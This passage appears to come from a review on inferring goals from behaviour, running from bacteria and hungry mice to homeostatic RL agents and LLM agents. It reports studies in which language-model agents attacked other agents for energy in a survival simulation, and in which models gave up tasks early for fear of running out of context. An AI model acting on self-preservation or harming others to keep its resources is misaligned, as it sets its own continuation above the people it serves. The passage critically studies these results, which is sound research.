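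- Some chemicals that the cells metabolise extensively do not attract them.
- Some chemicals that they cannot metabolise do attract them.
- A chemical still attracts them when another usable one is already present.
- Chemicals with similar structures compete as attractants, but chemicals with unrelated structures do not.
- Some mutants no longer swim toward a chemical that they can still metabolise.

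Adler concluded that extensive metabolism "is not required, or sufficient, for chemotaxis". The competition result also suggests that the cells respond to chemicals binding to their receptors, rather than to energy gain. If an experimenter surrounds the cells with a uniformly high concentration of one chemical, it occupies the receptors that bind it, and the cells cannot follow a gradient of another chemical that needs the same receptors. A response to energy gain would not depend on the chemicals' shape. In 1971 Hazelbauer and Adler identified the galactose receptor as a specific protein that binds the sugar.

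Galactose is a proxy for energy, like the lamp on Walter's hutch. The galactose receptor's function is very probably to find food, because a cell that swims toward sugar usually gets something to eat. But for this part of the cell's behaviour, the goal "reach more galactose, or something shaped like it" predicts what the cell does when only the chemical or only the energy is present, and "gain energy" does not.

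### Sensing energy from inside

The same tests give the opposite results to Adler's in another bacterium, *Azospirillum brasilense*, according to earlier work reported by Egbert and colleagues.

| Test | Adler's *E. coli* | *A. brasilense* |
|---|---|---|
| Offer a similar chemical that the cell cannot metabolise | It still attracts | It does not attract |
| Prevent the cell from metabolising one attractant | It still attracts | It stops attracting, but others still work |
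| Add another usable chemical to the surroundings | Attraction continues | Attraction to every chemical tested stops |

In *A. brasilense*, the chemicals that best support growth are also the strongest attractants. An observer who saw either species gather around ordinary sugar would have no reason to suspect a difference between them.

Adler's conclusion does not cover everything *E. coli* does, either. He gave glycerol as an example of a food that fails to attract the bacteria, but Igor Zhulin and his collaborators later saw *E. coli* swim toward it at similar concentrations. Researchers have also found signs that metabolism affects its response to proline and succinate, and its movement toward oxygen depends on the cell using the oxygen. The sugar experiments still show that *E. coli* has receptors that work without energy gain, but they do not rule out others that require it.

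*Characterization of CetA and CetB, a bipartite energy taxis system* describes two receptors involved in *energy taxis*, movement guided by changes in the cell's own energy production. Aer responds to the electron transport system, a chain of molecules that captures energy as it passes electrons along. Tsr binds the amino acid serine outside the cell but also responds to the *proton motive force*, the electrochemical difference across the membrane that powers much of what the cell does.

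Aer holds a small molecule called FAD, which gains or loses an electron as conditions in the electron transport system change. According to *Campylobacter jejuni uses energy taxis and a dehydrogenase enzyme for l-fucose chemotaxis*, this alters Aer's shape and so the activity of CheA, an enzyme that the sugar receptors also control. A researcher who recorded only CheA could not tell whether a change came from sugar outside the cell or energy production inside it. Even a recording from a single receptor could be ambiguous if that receptor were Tsr.

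The claim that a bacterium seeks oxygen means different things depending on how the bacterium senses it. The review *Bacterial aerotaxis* distinguishes receptors that bind oxygen directly from those, like Aer, that register its effect on energy production. Two species, one with each kind of receptor, might collect in the same layer of a pond. An experimenter could tell them apart by supplying a different chemical that accepts electrons in place of oxygen. The chemical should attract a cell guided by energy production, if the cell can use it, but not a cell that detects only oxygen. Bacteria also use energy taxis to respond to light and some foods, so for a cell with Aer, energy production describes what these sources have in common better than any single source does.

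Bhattarai, Moore and colleagues (2026) report in *Aer is a bidirectional redox sensor mediating negative chemotaxis to antibiotic-induced ROS* that the Aer receptor also guides *E. coli* away from strongly oxidising surroundings, including antibiotics that generate damaging forms of oxygen. The receptor's signal therefore relates to danger as well as fuel.

The proton motive force drives the flagella, so when it falls, the cell's swimming could change because Tsr has detected the fall or because the motors have lost power. The second possibility resembles Fletcher's explanation of the tortoise, in which a weak battery fails to turn the steering motor. Deleting the gene for Tsr would help distinguish the two, since any effect that remained could not depend on that receptor.

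### A cell with no separate gauge

Even Aer is a sensor separate from the energy production it responds to, so a mutation could in principle make its signal inaccurate. Egbert and colleagues asked whether a cell could do without any such sensor. They call chemotaxis *metabolism-based* when metabolism itself controls movement, rather than just influencing a dedicated pathway as it does in energy taxis.

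The simulated cell takes in two resources, one that supplies energy and one that supplies material. A catalyst inside the cell combines them to make more of itself. The catalyst also breaks down, so without enough of both resources the cell eventually stops working. At each moment the cell either runs forward or tumbles in place, and its chance of tumbling is proportional to the amount of catalyst. The cell therefore mostly stays where it is when its metabolism is going well and travels when it is starving.

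With this rule, the model reproduced some of the patterns known from *A. brasilense*. This mechanism may also evolve easily. In an earlier simulation by Goldstein and Soyer, stopping where resources are plentiful evolved fairly readily, whereas something like *E. coli*'s gradient climbing evolved only under special conditions. Egbert and colleagues present their model as a proof of concept and leave open whether any real bacterium works this way.

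The false-gauge test requires an experimenter to change the reading and leave the resource alone, but in the simulated cell the catalyst is both the product of metabolism and the thing that controls movement. Adding catalyst would not give a false reading, because it would also speed up the metabolism. A sugar that the cell couldn't use would have no effect, since it would produce no catalyst. The case for saying that movement is directed at keeping metabolism going is therefore stronger for this cell than for the galactose response of *E. coli*, even though nothing in the cell stores or represents a target.

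Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, compared simple cells that respond only to their surroundings with cells that respond only to their metabolism, and found situations in which each kind failed to prolong its survival. The first kind may keep moving toward a chemical it has no use for, while the second cannot react to anything until its metabolism has changed. A simple switch between the two kinds of response was enough to combine them. *E. coli* appears to have both kinds of sensitivity, which makes it hard to name one energy goal for the whole cell.

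### Rats that overate and would not work

An observer can measure little about a swimming bacterium apart from where it goes. With a rat, one can also measure how much it eats, how hard it works for food and how bad the food must taste before it refuses. Mid-twentieth-century psychologists generally treated all three as measures of one *drive*, an internal state that raises the tendency to seek food. They thought that a *need*, the gap between the energy the body has and the energy it requires, produced the drive, and that eating reduced the drive.

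In 1950, Neal Miller, C. J. Bailey and J. A. F. Stevenson found that the measures could give conflicting results. They damaged part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, in rats. Rats with such damage were already known to eat far more than usual and become very fat, which suggested greater hunger. But when they had to press a bar for food or lift a weighted lid to reach it, they worked less than intact rats. Adding bitter quinine to the food also put them off sooner.

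Someone who measured only eating would conclude that the damage had increased hunger, while someone who measured only work would conclude that it had reduced hunger. The two results make more sense if the damage mainly affected what stops a meal. A rat that starts eating for ordinary reasons but stops late will eat a lot without being especially keen to get food. But in the 1970s other researchers found that rats with similar damage could work about as hard as intact ones if they had learned the task before the operation, so part of the difference between the two results may have come from how the rats were trained.

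Miller's argument from such cases does not depend on how this one is explained. Every measure of a drive can be affected by something unrelated to the drive. A full stomach limits eating, weakness limits bar pressing, and a change in taste alters the response to quinine. A change in the drive is the best explanation when measures subject to different influences all move together. If they diverge, at least one of them is measuring something else.

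He also used thirst to show when it is useful to assume a drive. An experimenter can make a rat thirsty by withholding water, giving it dry food or injecting salt solution, and can measure how much it drinks, how fast it presses a bar for water and how much quinine it tolerates. Linking each cause directly to each effect takes nine rules. Linking the three causes to a single state called thirst, and that state to the three effects, takes six. With only one cause and one effect, assuming thirst would add a rule without explaining anything more. The simplification is justified only if the causes are interchangeable, so that a rat that drinks more after the injection than after the dry food also presses faster and tolerates more quinine. A robot's owner could apply the same test to "wanting to recharge" by comparing how far the robot will travel to a dock, how steep a ramp it will climb and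 how long it will wait in a queue.

### Neurons that respond to hunger

Researchers can now look for the drive inside the brain. Much of their work concerns *AgRP neurons*, cells in the hypothalamus named after a molecule they release, agouti-related peptide. *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation* (So, Hu and colleagues, 2023) summarises what controls them. During a fast, the hormone ghrelin rises and makes the neurons more active, while leptin and insulin, two hormones that normally inhibit them, fall. Adult mice that lose their AgRP neurons starve.

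Stimulating the neurons has the opposite effect. In *optogenetics*, researchers give chosen neurons a light-sensitive protein, then make them fire by shining light through a fibre in the brain. When researchers stimulate the AgRP neurons of a mouse that has eaten its fill, the mouse eats greedily and will press levers for food. Until about 2015, the neurons therefore seemed to signal the state of the body's energy reserves, with hormones setting their level of activity and that activity driving the search for food.

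Several laboratories then recorded the neurons in freely moving mice. When a hungry mouse saw or smelled food, their activity fell within seconds, often before the mouse had taken a bite. The mouse had not yet gained any energy, and hormones change much too slowly to explain the drop.

So and colleagues found that AgRP neuron activity can fall without the sight of food. When they dropped a small wooden dowel into the cages of mice that had fasted overnight, activity fell, as it did for a pellet of peanut butter. Perhaps a hungry mouse treats almost any new object as possible food. Mice cannot use the calories in wood, so this fall cannot have reflected a change in the mouse's energy. The hormonal signal still mattered, because in fasted mice whose AgRP neurons lacked the receptor for ghrelin, neither the dowel nor the peanut butter reduced activity. After six hours without food, those mice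 also took about twice as long as normal mice to find a piece of sweet cereal buried in their bedding.

Reichenbach, Clarke and colleagues (2022) review evidence, in *Metabolic sensing in AgRP neurons integrates homeostatic state with dopamine signalling*, that AgRP neuron activity stays down only if the gut signals that energy has arrived, and that the size of the lasting drop depends on the number of calories. They also studied mice lacking an enzyme that AgRP neurons need to sense the body's fuel. The first piece of peanut butter lowered activity as much in these mice as in normal ones, but with repeated experience the drop grew larger only in the normal mice. The neurons seem to start with a prediction based on the senses and adjust it according to the energy the food supplies.

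The altered mice also worked less for sugar when fasting, which suggests that the fuel signal contributes to the drive. However, this signal is an average over many cells. When Reichenbach and colleagues raised the glucose around individual AgRP neurons from normal mice, 10 of the 21 became more active, 7 became less active and 4 did not respond.

### Eating after the signal has gone

If AgRP activity collapses before a meal, it is unclear how AgRP neurons could cause eating. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal*, suspected that the neurons' earlier activity causes it. They took mice that had eaten freely, used light to stimulate their AgRP neurons for an hour with no food in the cage, and provided food only after switching the light off. The mice ate nearly as much as they did after an overnight fast.

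After just one minute of stimulation, mice ate an average of 0.34 g in the test, compared with 0.14 g without stimulation. The amount rose with longer stimulation and levelled off at about 30 minutes. Delaying the food until 30 minutes after stimulation ended reduced the meal only modestly. Chen and colleagues infer that something downstream of the AgRP neurons accumulates their signal and holds it. They did not record the neurons after such long stimulation, so some might have kept firing. In earlier recordings, however, 31 of 33 neurons returned to normal as soon as about five minutes of stimulation ended, and the other two did so within two minutes.

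The mice did better on Miller's test than the damaged rats did. After an hour of stimulation, they also worked for food, on a schedule that required more presses for each successive pellet. On average, they pressed the food lever 223 times and an identical lever that did nothing 28 times. Eating and working for food both increased, which is good evidence that the stimulation raised something like a general drive for food.

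Thirst works differently. When Chen and colleagues stimulated a set of neurons that promote drinking while water was available, mice licked about 500 times, compared with 3 times without stimulation. An hour of stimulation before water was available did not affect later drinking. So a researcher cannot assume that two resource signals affect behaviour with the same timing, even in the same animal.

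Chen and colleagues let the mice choose between two flavoured gels without calories, then repeatedly gave them the less popular gel just after stimulating their AgRP neurons. The mice came to prefer that gel. As with *E. coli* and the unusable sugar, a system that normally serves energy intake had made the mice prefer something that supplied no energy. The immediate goal in such a case is a flavour, whatever the function of the neurons may be.

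The stimulated mice did not press a lever to switch off their AgRP neurons, although the older theory of drives treats hunger as a state that animals act to get rid of. Mice that had learned to use the lever with food around pressed it to switch the neurons on. Mice that had learned without food hardly pressed at all, so the stimulation itself was not rewarding and had probably gained its value from making food more rewarding. In other experiments, published in 2015, mice avoided flavours and places they had experienced during stimulation. Timing may explain the difference, because the neurons in those experiments were still firing when the mice tasted the flavour, while in Chen and colleagues' flavour test they had stopped.

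### Separating need from motivation

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *A normative framework dissociates need and motivation in hypothalamic neurons*, tried to determine exactly what AgRP neurons signal by comparing them with neurons in the lateral hypothalamus that carry leptin receptors (LepR neurons). Stimulating either group makes mice eat.

Kim and colleagues define need differently from the older theory. For them it is the *predicted* deficit, the body's present shortfall plus the change that the animal can expect. A hungry mouse that has just found food still lacks energy, but its predicted deficit has shrunk. Motivation M then builds up from need N over time:

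M(t) = ∫ (a × N − leak) dt

The sum starts when the animal gains access to the food. The parameter *a* sets how strongly need counts, and the leak reduces motivation. The animal acts while M is above a threshold K. The researchers recorded both groups of neurons in hungry mice during four events, using four or five mice for each group.

| Event | AgRP neurons | LepR neurons |
|---|---|---|
| The mouse leaves its shelter to get food | Activity falls | Activity rises |
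| It touches the food | Activity falls | Activity rises |
| A door cuts it off from the food | Activity rises | No clear change |
| It gives up on food hung too high to reach | Activity rises | Activity falls |

Each pattern matched the model's prediction, with AgRP neurons following need and LepR neurons following motivation. For AgRP neurons, the rises in activity are more informative than the falls, because earlier recordings had already shown that activity falls when food appears, and the definition of need allows for that. In the door event, the experimenter had to chase or push the mouse back into its shelter before closing the door, which might itself have affected the neurons. The hanging food avoids this problem, since the mouse gave up on its own.

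In three of the four rows, the two groups of neurons respond in opposite ways. LepR neurons might therefore carry an inverted need signal, with activity falling as need rises, and on the simple tests this explanation fitted their activity about as well as motivation did. To decide between the two explanations, Kim and colleagues recorded mice through a whole sequence of getting food, eating it and losing access to it, and fitted the models to individual trials. Over this longer sequence, motivation fitted LepR activity better than inverted need, and need fitted AgRP activity better than inverted motivation. That result came from only six mice with AgRP recordings and four with LepR recordings, and a model that Kim and colleagues did not test could fit better still.

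They then stimulated each group for 10 seconds in well-fed mice with food close by. Eating stopped as soon as the light went off when they stimulated LepR neurons, but continued for a while when they stimulated AgRP neurons. The equation explains this delay. If stimulating AgRP neurons sets N to 1, a is 1, the leak is 0.5 per second and the threshold is 2, then motivation (M) rises by 0.5 each second. The mouse starts to eat after 4 seconds, and M reaches 5 when the light goes off. M then falls by 0.5 each second, taking another 6 seconds to return to the threshold. Stimulating the LepR neurons drives motivation directly, without this build-up, so no accumulated motivation keeps the mouse eating afterwards.

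The equation does not easily explain the hour-long experiment of Chen and colleagues. They stopped the stimulation before giving the mice access to food. Because the equation's sum starts only at access, motivation should not have accumulated, yet the mice ate heavily. Either the build-up can begin without food in reach or a second, slower process is involved. Kim and colleagues also caution that light can drive neurons harder than they ever fire naturally, and that their model covers only the pursuit of food whose location the mouse already knows.

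### What a recording leaves open

A recording of AgRP activity during an ordinary day would not be enough to show what the neurons do, because hunger, finding food and eating follow one another too regularly for a correlation to separate the possible explanations. The activity rises as the mouse goes without food, falls when the mouse finds some and stays low through the meal. This pattern would fit a signal that tracks the body's energy but falls a little early, one that predicts food, or one that drives the search for food and ends when the search does. It might even suggest that the neurons suppress eating, since the mouse eats when they are less active.

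Interventions can separate the three roles. Reichenbach and colleagues injected glucose into mice, which supplies energy without the sight or taste of food, much like charging the robot's battery in secret. AgRP activity fell, so the neurons do respond to fuel, although in normal mice that had been fasting the activity soon recovered. The wooden dowel changed what the mouse could expect but not its energy, and activity fell again. Stimulating the neurons changed their activity without changing the mouse's energy or what it could expect, and the mouse ate. These results give some evidence that AgRP neurons play all three roles, but the name "hunger neurons" obscures the need for a separate experiment on each.

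A signal's role also doesn't establish what the animal's goal is. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their well-trained mice might have run to the food partly out of habit, which an outcome devaluation test could check. A mouse's trips to the food could be habits even if an accurate signal of its energy deficit started every one of them.

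## Artificial agents given an energy supply

The designer of an artificial agent, unlike an experimenter studying a mouse, can choose where to put the resource signal. The designer can calculate the agent's reward from its energy level, write the level as a number in the text that a language model reads, or give the agent a supply that really runs out, such as a limit on how much text it can process. Any of these agents may behave as if it is protecting its supply, but the evidence that this is its goal varies with the design.

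### Reward as a fall in drive

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turned the old theory of drives into a rule for learning. They represent an animal's internal state as a list of numbers H, one for each variable the body regulates, such as blood sugar or temperature. Each variable has a set point, h*, which is its reference value. Drive is the distance of the whole state from the set points:

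D(H) = ( Σ |h* − h|ⁿ )^(1/m)

The exponents n and m determine how steeply drive grows with the gap. If an outcome changes the internal state by K, its reward is the resulting fall in drive:

r = D(H) − D(H + K)

Suppose an agent regulates only its energy, with a set point of 100. If n is 2 and m is 1, its drive is the square of the gap between its energy level and the set point. At level 40, a meal of 20 reduces the gap from 60 to 40 and the drive from 3,600 to 1,600, so the reward is 2,000. At level 80, the same meal reduces the drive from 400 to 0, for a reward of 400. At level 100, it overshoots the set point and raises the drive to 400, so the reward is −400. The reward for food therefore depends on the agent's need, without a separate rule for hunger. With several needs and a larger m, a serious shortage of one thing also lowers the reward for obtaining another.

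Keramati and Gutkin proved that an agent that maximises this reward over time also keeps its drive as low as possible over time, provided it discounts the future. Laurencon, Ségerie and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents*, derived a version for continuous time that shows why:

total reward = starting drive + ln(γ) × total drive

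Both totals are discounted by the factor γ. The agent can't change its starting drive, and the logarithm of γ is negative because γ is below 1, so the agent can get more reward only by keeping its drive lower along the way. Without discounting, the total reward depends only on where the agent starts and ends, so an agent that let its battery run almost flat and then refilled it would get as much reward as one that kept it steady.

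The rule can also make an agent act before it has any need. Alcohol injections lower an animal's body temperature. When a signal came before each daily injection, animals learned over about a week to counteract the drop. When the experimenters then left out the alcohol, the animals' temperature rose above normal. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agent learned to do the same. An observer who expected regulation to start only after a reading had changed would misinterpret this behaviour.

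The agent's reward is accurate only if its estimate of K is. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the agent estimates K from taste and smell. They cite an experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a new key that delivered water to the mouth, but not one that delivered it straight to the stomach. Yet when the water came partly by each route, the animals stopped after the same total amount. Apparently they learned to peck because of the sensation of drinking, but stopped because of the water itself. An animal that learns this way will also work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but has no calories. The proof that reward-seeking produces stability holds only if the sensory estimates are right on average.

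### A simulated animal that kept collecting blue balls

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* (2024), Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues trained a neural network to control a simulated four-legged animal with eight joints. The animal needed two nutrients, red and blue, which it could get from balls of the matching colour. It sensed its posture, the distance to nearby balls and its own two nutrient levels. One ball supplied as much of its nutrient as the body used in about 670 time steps, or 33 simulated seconds. The animal "died" if either level went too far above or below its set point.

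The reward was proportional to the fall in the squared distance from the set points, minus small penalties for bad posture and effort. The animal learned to walk and find food, although the reward had no direct term for either, and it chose balls of the colour that supplied what it lacked.

In later tests, balls of every colour had the same mixture of nutrients. When the mixture was mostly red, the animals ended up with more of the red nutrient than the researchers' formula predicted. Yoshida and colleagues suggest that animals short of the blue nutrient kept collecting blue balls, as they had learned to do, although these now supplied mostly red. If so, the trained network used colour as a proxy for nutrient content, and sought blue balls when its blue reading was low even if they could do little to raise it.

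Training had stopped before the tests, so the network could not learn that the balls had changed, and its behaviour is not a sign of stupidity. Yoshida and colleagues note that a real insect can learn a new association between colour and nutrient in a few hours.

They also gave the same reward to animals with different bodies. One kind of animal could convert a surplus of either nutrient into the one it lacked, and it ate both foods only when it was short of both nutrients. An observer inferring the reward function from the animals' diets, without knowing about their metabolism, would probably conclude that the two kinds of animal had different rewards.

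### Whether the rewarded state is the agent's goal

Yoshida and colleagues rewarded the simulated animal for nutritional balance, but the reward only guided its training. Once the network was fixed, deleting the reward function would not have changed the animal's behaviour. Nutritional balance is therefore the function of that behaviour, but the reward does not establish that it is also the animal's goal. To find the goal, someone would have to intervene, for example by giving the animal a false reading or changing what the balls contain.

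Laurencon and colleagues' agent is a stronger candidate for having the rewarded state as its goal. It moves around a simulated room that contains several resources, and it gets tired and has to sleep. It starts with no model of its own body, learns to predict how each action will change its internal state, and then picks the action it predicts will lead to the least drive now and later. Because the agent uses the drive function in each decision, changing that function could change its very next action. After training, the agent's estimates of future drive were lowest near whichever resource it lacked. Its designers supplied the drive function in advance, but a thermostat's goal also comes from outside it.

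An agent can also come to favour staying in operation without any reward for it. *Modulation of viability signals for self-regulatory control* (Ovalle and Lucas, 2020) uses the video game Flappy Bird, in which a bird falls unless it keeps flapping and has to pass through gaps between pipes. Instead of the game's score, the agent received a signal that was 1 while it was in the game and 0 when it was not, and nothing marked either value as good. Its only built-in rule was to avoid surprising readings of this signal, where the surprise of a reading is −ln of the probability the agent gives it.

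At first the bird lasted between 19 and 62 steps, so nearly all its readings were 1. If an agent expects a 1 with a probability of 95%, another 1 has a surprise of 0.05, while a 0 has a surprise of 3. The agent learned to avoid zeros by learning to fly. The goal of "staying in the game" predicts its behaviour well, but its designers specified only a preference for the familiar. If the signal had usually been 0, the same rule would have favoured 0.

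### Proposals for interoceptive machines

Some researchers want to give machines a counterpart to *interoception*, the sensing of the body's internal state. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) proposes separating an agent's internal variables from its surroundings, so that the outside world affects them only through a boundary, and deriving the agent's basic reward from those variables.

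Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, adds criteria that an experimenter could measure. The machine must keep an accurate estimate of its own state, hold its internal variables within limits when something disturbs them, adjust its learning or caution as its uncertainty changes, and change its subgoals when its internal state deteriorates. The second criterion is close to Powers's test for a controlled variable. Candia-Rivera also distinguishes signals that affect control from *telemetry*, which the machine records but doesn't use. By this standard, a robot's battery reading is telemetry if the robot logs it but drives on a fixed timetable.

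One of his formulas subtracts a penalty for internal imbalance from the reward for the task:

reward = task reward − λ × imbalance

Candia-Rivera suggests that this may stop success at the task from making up for severe internal damage. The formula alone does not ensure that, because if λ is 1, a task worth 60 is still worth doing when it causes an imbalance of 50. To ensure it, the penalty would have to grow beyond any possible task reward as the machine neared its limits. He writes that artificial systems "do not possess existential concern", and does not claim that meeting the criteria would give a machine anything at stake.

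Other proposals would let low energy impair the machine. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists ways to do this in a simulation, such as making the sensors less precise or the motors weaker as energy falls. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) calls a body *vulnerable* if a poor internal state makes that state harder to correct. Walter's tortoise was vulnerable because a low battery weakened the amplifier it needed to find the lamp. Vulnerability gives energy more influence over behaviour but also makes that behaviour harder to interpret, since a machine may fail to seek its charger simply because it is too weak.

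### Energy as a number in a prompt

A language model can play an agent with an energy supply even if nobody has trained it to regulate one. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, put such agents on a 30-by-30 grid based on Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures competing for food. At each step, the model received a text description of its surroundings and its current energy, and wrote its next action. Moving used 2 units of energy, staying put used 1 and reproducing used 150. An agent gained 50 units by stepping onto an energy source and died if it ran out. Agents could also share energy or kill one another for it.

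Masumori and Ikegami did not instruct the agents to survive, but they described running out of energy as dying, listed each agent's age as "steps survived", and asked each agent for its "thoughts and feelings". In preliminary trials, they replaced "attack and kill" with milder wording and saw similar behaviour.

In the scarcity trials, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source on the grid. An attacker could gain the other's remaining energy, enough for at most 20 more steps. In separate trials, an agent was told to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps and warned that the way led through poison that would soon kill it. A comparison group had a safe route. The table gives the percentage of trials with each result.

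| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Obeyed, poison route | Obeyed, safe route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 16.7 | 0 | 33.3 | 100 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 16.7 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 33.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
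| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 83.3 | 100 |

Masumori and Ikegami do not state the number of trials, but every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the reported averages and standard deviations for sharing fit exactly six trials per condition. If there were six, GPT-4o attacked in five of them, and in one of six when an extra sentence told it that this was a game. If that sentence made no difference, a gap that wide would still occur by chance about 8% of the time. The attack rates of zero are also uncertain, because a model that attacks in a third of trials would go six trials without attacking about 9% of the time.

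### A survival goal or a survival story

Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on human writing gives the models survival instincts. A rival explanation is that the models imitate how characters in stories behave when they are starving. GPT-4o's reaction to the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" fits imitation well, because the sentence changed what sort of text would naturally follow but not the energy supply, the energy used by actions or the rules about death. Masumori and Ikegami take the same result as a sign that the attacks under the original prompt reflected a real instinct. A defender of that reading could say that the model believed its life was at stake until it read the sentence. But Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked just as often with the sentence as without it, so neither account covers every model.

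Miller's argument about drives suggests also checking whether different measures agree. GPT-4o attacked for energy and usually avoided the poison, as an agent with a survival goal should. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half its trials but always walked into the poison. Claude 3.5 Haiku usually avoided the poison but gave its energy away. A single tendency toward self-preservation does not easily explain how Gemini and Claude behaved, unless other goals sometimes outweigh it.

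In the poison trials, the models that always obeyed made only about half as much progress north as they did on the safe route, so the poison presumably killed them before they reached the treasure. An agent that cared only about the treasure would therefore also have good reason to hesitate, because a dead agent can't collect it. GPT-4o-mini obeyed in only half its trials even when the route was safe, so some of its failures on the poison route probably had nothing to do with fear of death.

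In other runs, agents on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being instructed to. Most did so as soon as they had roughly the 150 units of energy it consumed, which left them with almost none. Masumori and Ikegami count this as survival-oriented behaviour, along with attacking for energy and giving it away. That category is so broad that it is hard to imagine what behaviour would be evidence against a survival instinct.

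A better test would keep the wording fixed and change the numbers. If the agent attacked less often when it had plenty of energy, or when attacking used more energy than it gained, its attacks would at least depend on energy. The experimenter could then keep the numbers fixed and rename energy "points" and death "removal". A survival goal should persist after the renaming if the model can still infer that it will stop acting when it has no points left. Even then, the goal might belong to the character and not to the model, as Goldstein and Lederman would expect.

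Newer models have since replaced all eight, and nobody seems to have repeated the two-agent trials on the newer ones. Related simulations use different designs. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026) describes food-dependent agents run on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again without survival tips, but that model is older than most of those Masumori and Ikegami tested. In *The Energy Society* (2026), agents spend energy on all the text they generate, with larger models spending more for the same amount, and earn it back by completing jobs or receiving donations. Smaller models were unexpectedly resilient when energy was scarce, but this may be because they spent less energy on text rather than because they had a stronger tendency to survive.

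### A context window that really fills up

The energy in these simulations is a number the experimenter makes up. A language model also has a real limit, its *context window*. This is the amount of text it can take into account at once, measured in *tokens* (words or parts of words). When a long task fills the window, the software around the model usually shortens the history to a summary, which is called *compaction*.

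Devoto, Vem and colleagues (2026), in *Letting Models Manage Their Own Context*, let four recent models decide when to compact their context. The main task was to answer 90 questions about US government finances by searching a large collection of documents. The researchers varied the context limit from 8,000 to 512,000 tokens and showed each model how much it had used. A model that went over the limit lost its oldest material, and after three failures its answer counted as wrong.

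They also told the models to consider compacting only once they had used 85% of the limit. With this instruction, most models waited until they were close to that point. Without it, some began much earlier:

- With a limit of 128,000 tokens, Kimi K3 typically first compacted at 29% of the limit, down from about 84% with the instruction.
- With a limit of 256,000, DeepSeek V4 Pro first compacted at 40%, down from 83%.
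- Claude Opus 5.5 almost never compacted with the instruction. Without it, and with a limit of 128,000, it typically began at 16%.

GPT-6.1 Sol was less sensitive to the instruction. For the other models, the instruction set the level at which they responded. This is good evidence that the usage reading affects behaviour, but weak evidence that preserving space is a model's own goal, because the researchers supplied the level.

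The early compaction without an instruction is more revealing. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than when the software managed the history for them. A model that saved space only to answer more questions correctly should not have lost so much accuracy while most of its window was empty. It may have misjudged how much space it would need, or learned to keep its context short whether or not this helps. Kimi's developers penalised it in training for working at excessive length, which Devoto and colleagues suggest as a possible cause.

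The same signal can also produce different responses. With a limit of 64,000 tokens, Opus usually responded to a low-space warning by giving its answer and finishing, while the other models mostly compacted and carried on. Finishing early also keeps Opus within the limit, but someone who defined concern for the resource as compaction would conclude that Opus had none. The comparison covers only four models, and small differences on 90 questions may be due to chance.

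### What the model thinks it has left

Whether a model needs more tokens depends on how many the task requires and how many are left, and the model can misestimate either. *Lost in Context* (2026) examines models that give up on problems because they predict they will run out of context, a tendency some researchers call *context anxiety*. Models that showed it overestimated the tokens they would need by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. If a problem takes 10,000 tokens and 11,000 are left, a model that overestimates by 24% would predict that it needs 12,400 and might stop, while one that underestimates by 19% would predict 8,100 and try.

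This comparison doesn't show that the wrong estimate causes models to give up, since something else about the model or the problem could cause both. But it is evidence against the explanation that models give up to save tokens, because when models got a problem wrong, the anxious ones had used more tokens than the others.

Competent agents can be poor judges of their own supply. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked five leading agents to keep predicting, as they worked, the most and the least they might still need to spend. An agent's general ability correlated only weakly (about 0.35) with its skill at these predictions. An agent that overspends may have misjudged its budget, so overspending alone does not show that the agent was indifferent to the budget.

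Unspent money doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was saving, since an agent that stops when the job is done also leaves money unspent. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) reports results for the same tasks run with budgets of $1, $5, $10 and $50, with the model told at each step how many tokens it had left. Larger budgets raised scores, especially for expensive models that could afford very little at the lowest level. But at $50 the models used only 64.7% of the budget on average, and many may have stopped because they treated the work as finished.

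Several other designs make thrift hard to interpret because they encourage or enforce it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) describes a tracker that shows an agent its remaining budget and advice on what to do at each level. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers* (2026), an agent that overfills its context can't use its ordinary tools until it clears some space. *ContextBudget* (2026) describes agents that see their remaining space and earn reward in training only if they stay within it, which combines a real limit with a signal in the reward. An agent that economises under these conditions may be following advice, doing the only thing it can, or repeating what training rewarded.

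*To Call or Not to Call* (2026) uses prompts that could separate a real limit from the model's estimate of it. The model has $10,000 to spend on web searches while it answers 500 questions, and the researchers vary the price of a search. One version of the prompt includes the number of searches left, while the other requires the model to work it out from the price and the searches already made. At $100 a search, a model that has made 40 searches has 60 left in both versions. If it searches more freely in one version, the difference must come from how it judges its supply, because the supply is the same.

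## Reading goals from a neural network's activations

When a language model with a limited number of searches decides whether to run another, it presumably estimates, somewhere in its network, how many it has left. The intermediate numbers a network computes while processing an input are called its *activations*. Researchers can record and change every one of them, which nobody can do with the activity in a mouse's brain. Even with this access, researchers can misjudge what a network is trying to achieve, because it is easy to confuse three findings: that the activations contain some information, that the network uses the information, and that the information works as a goal.

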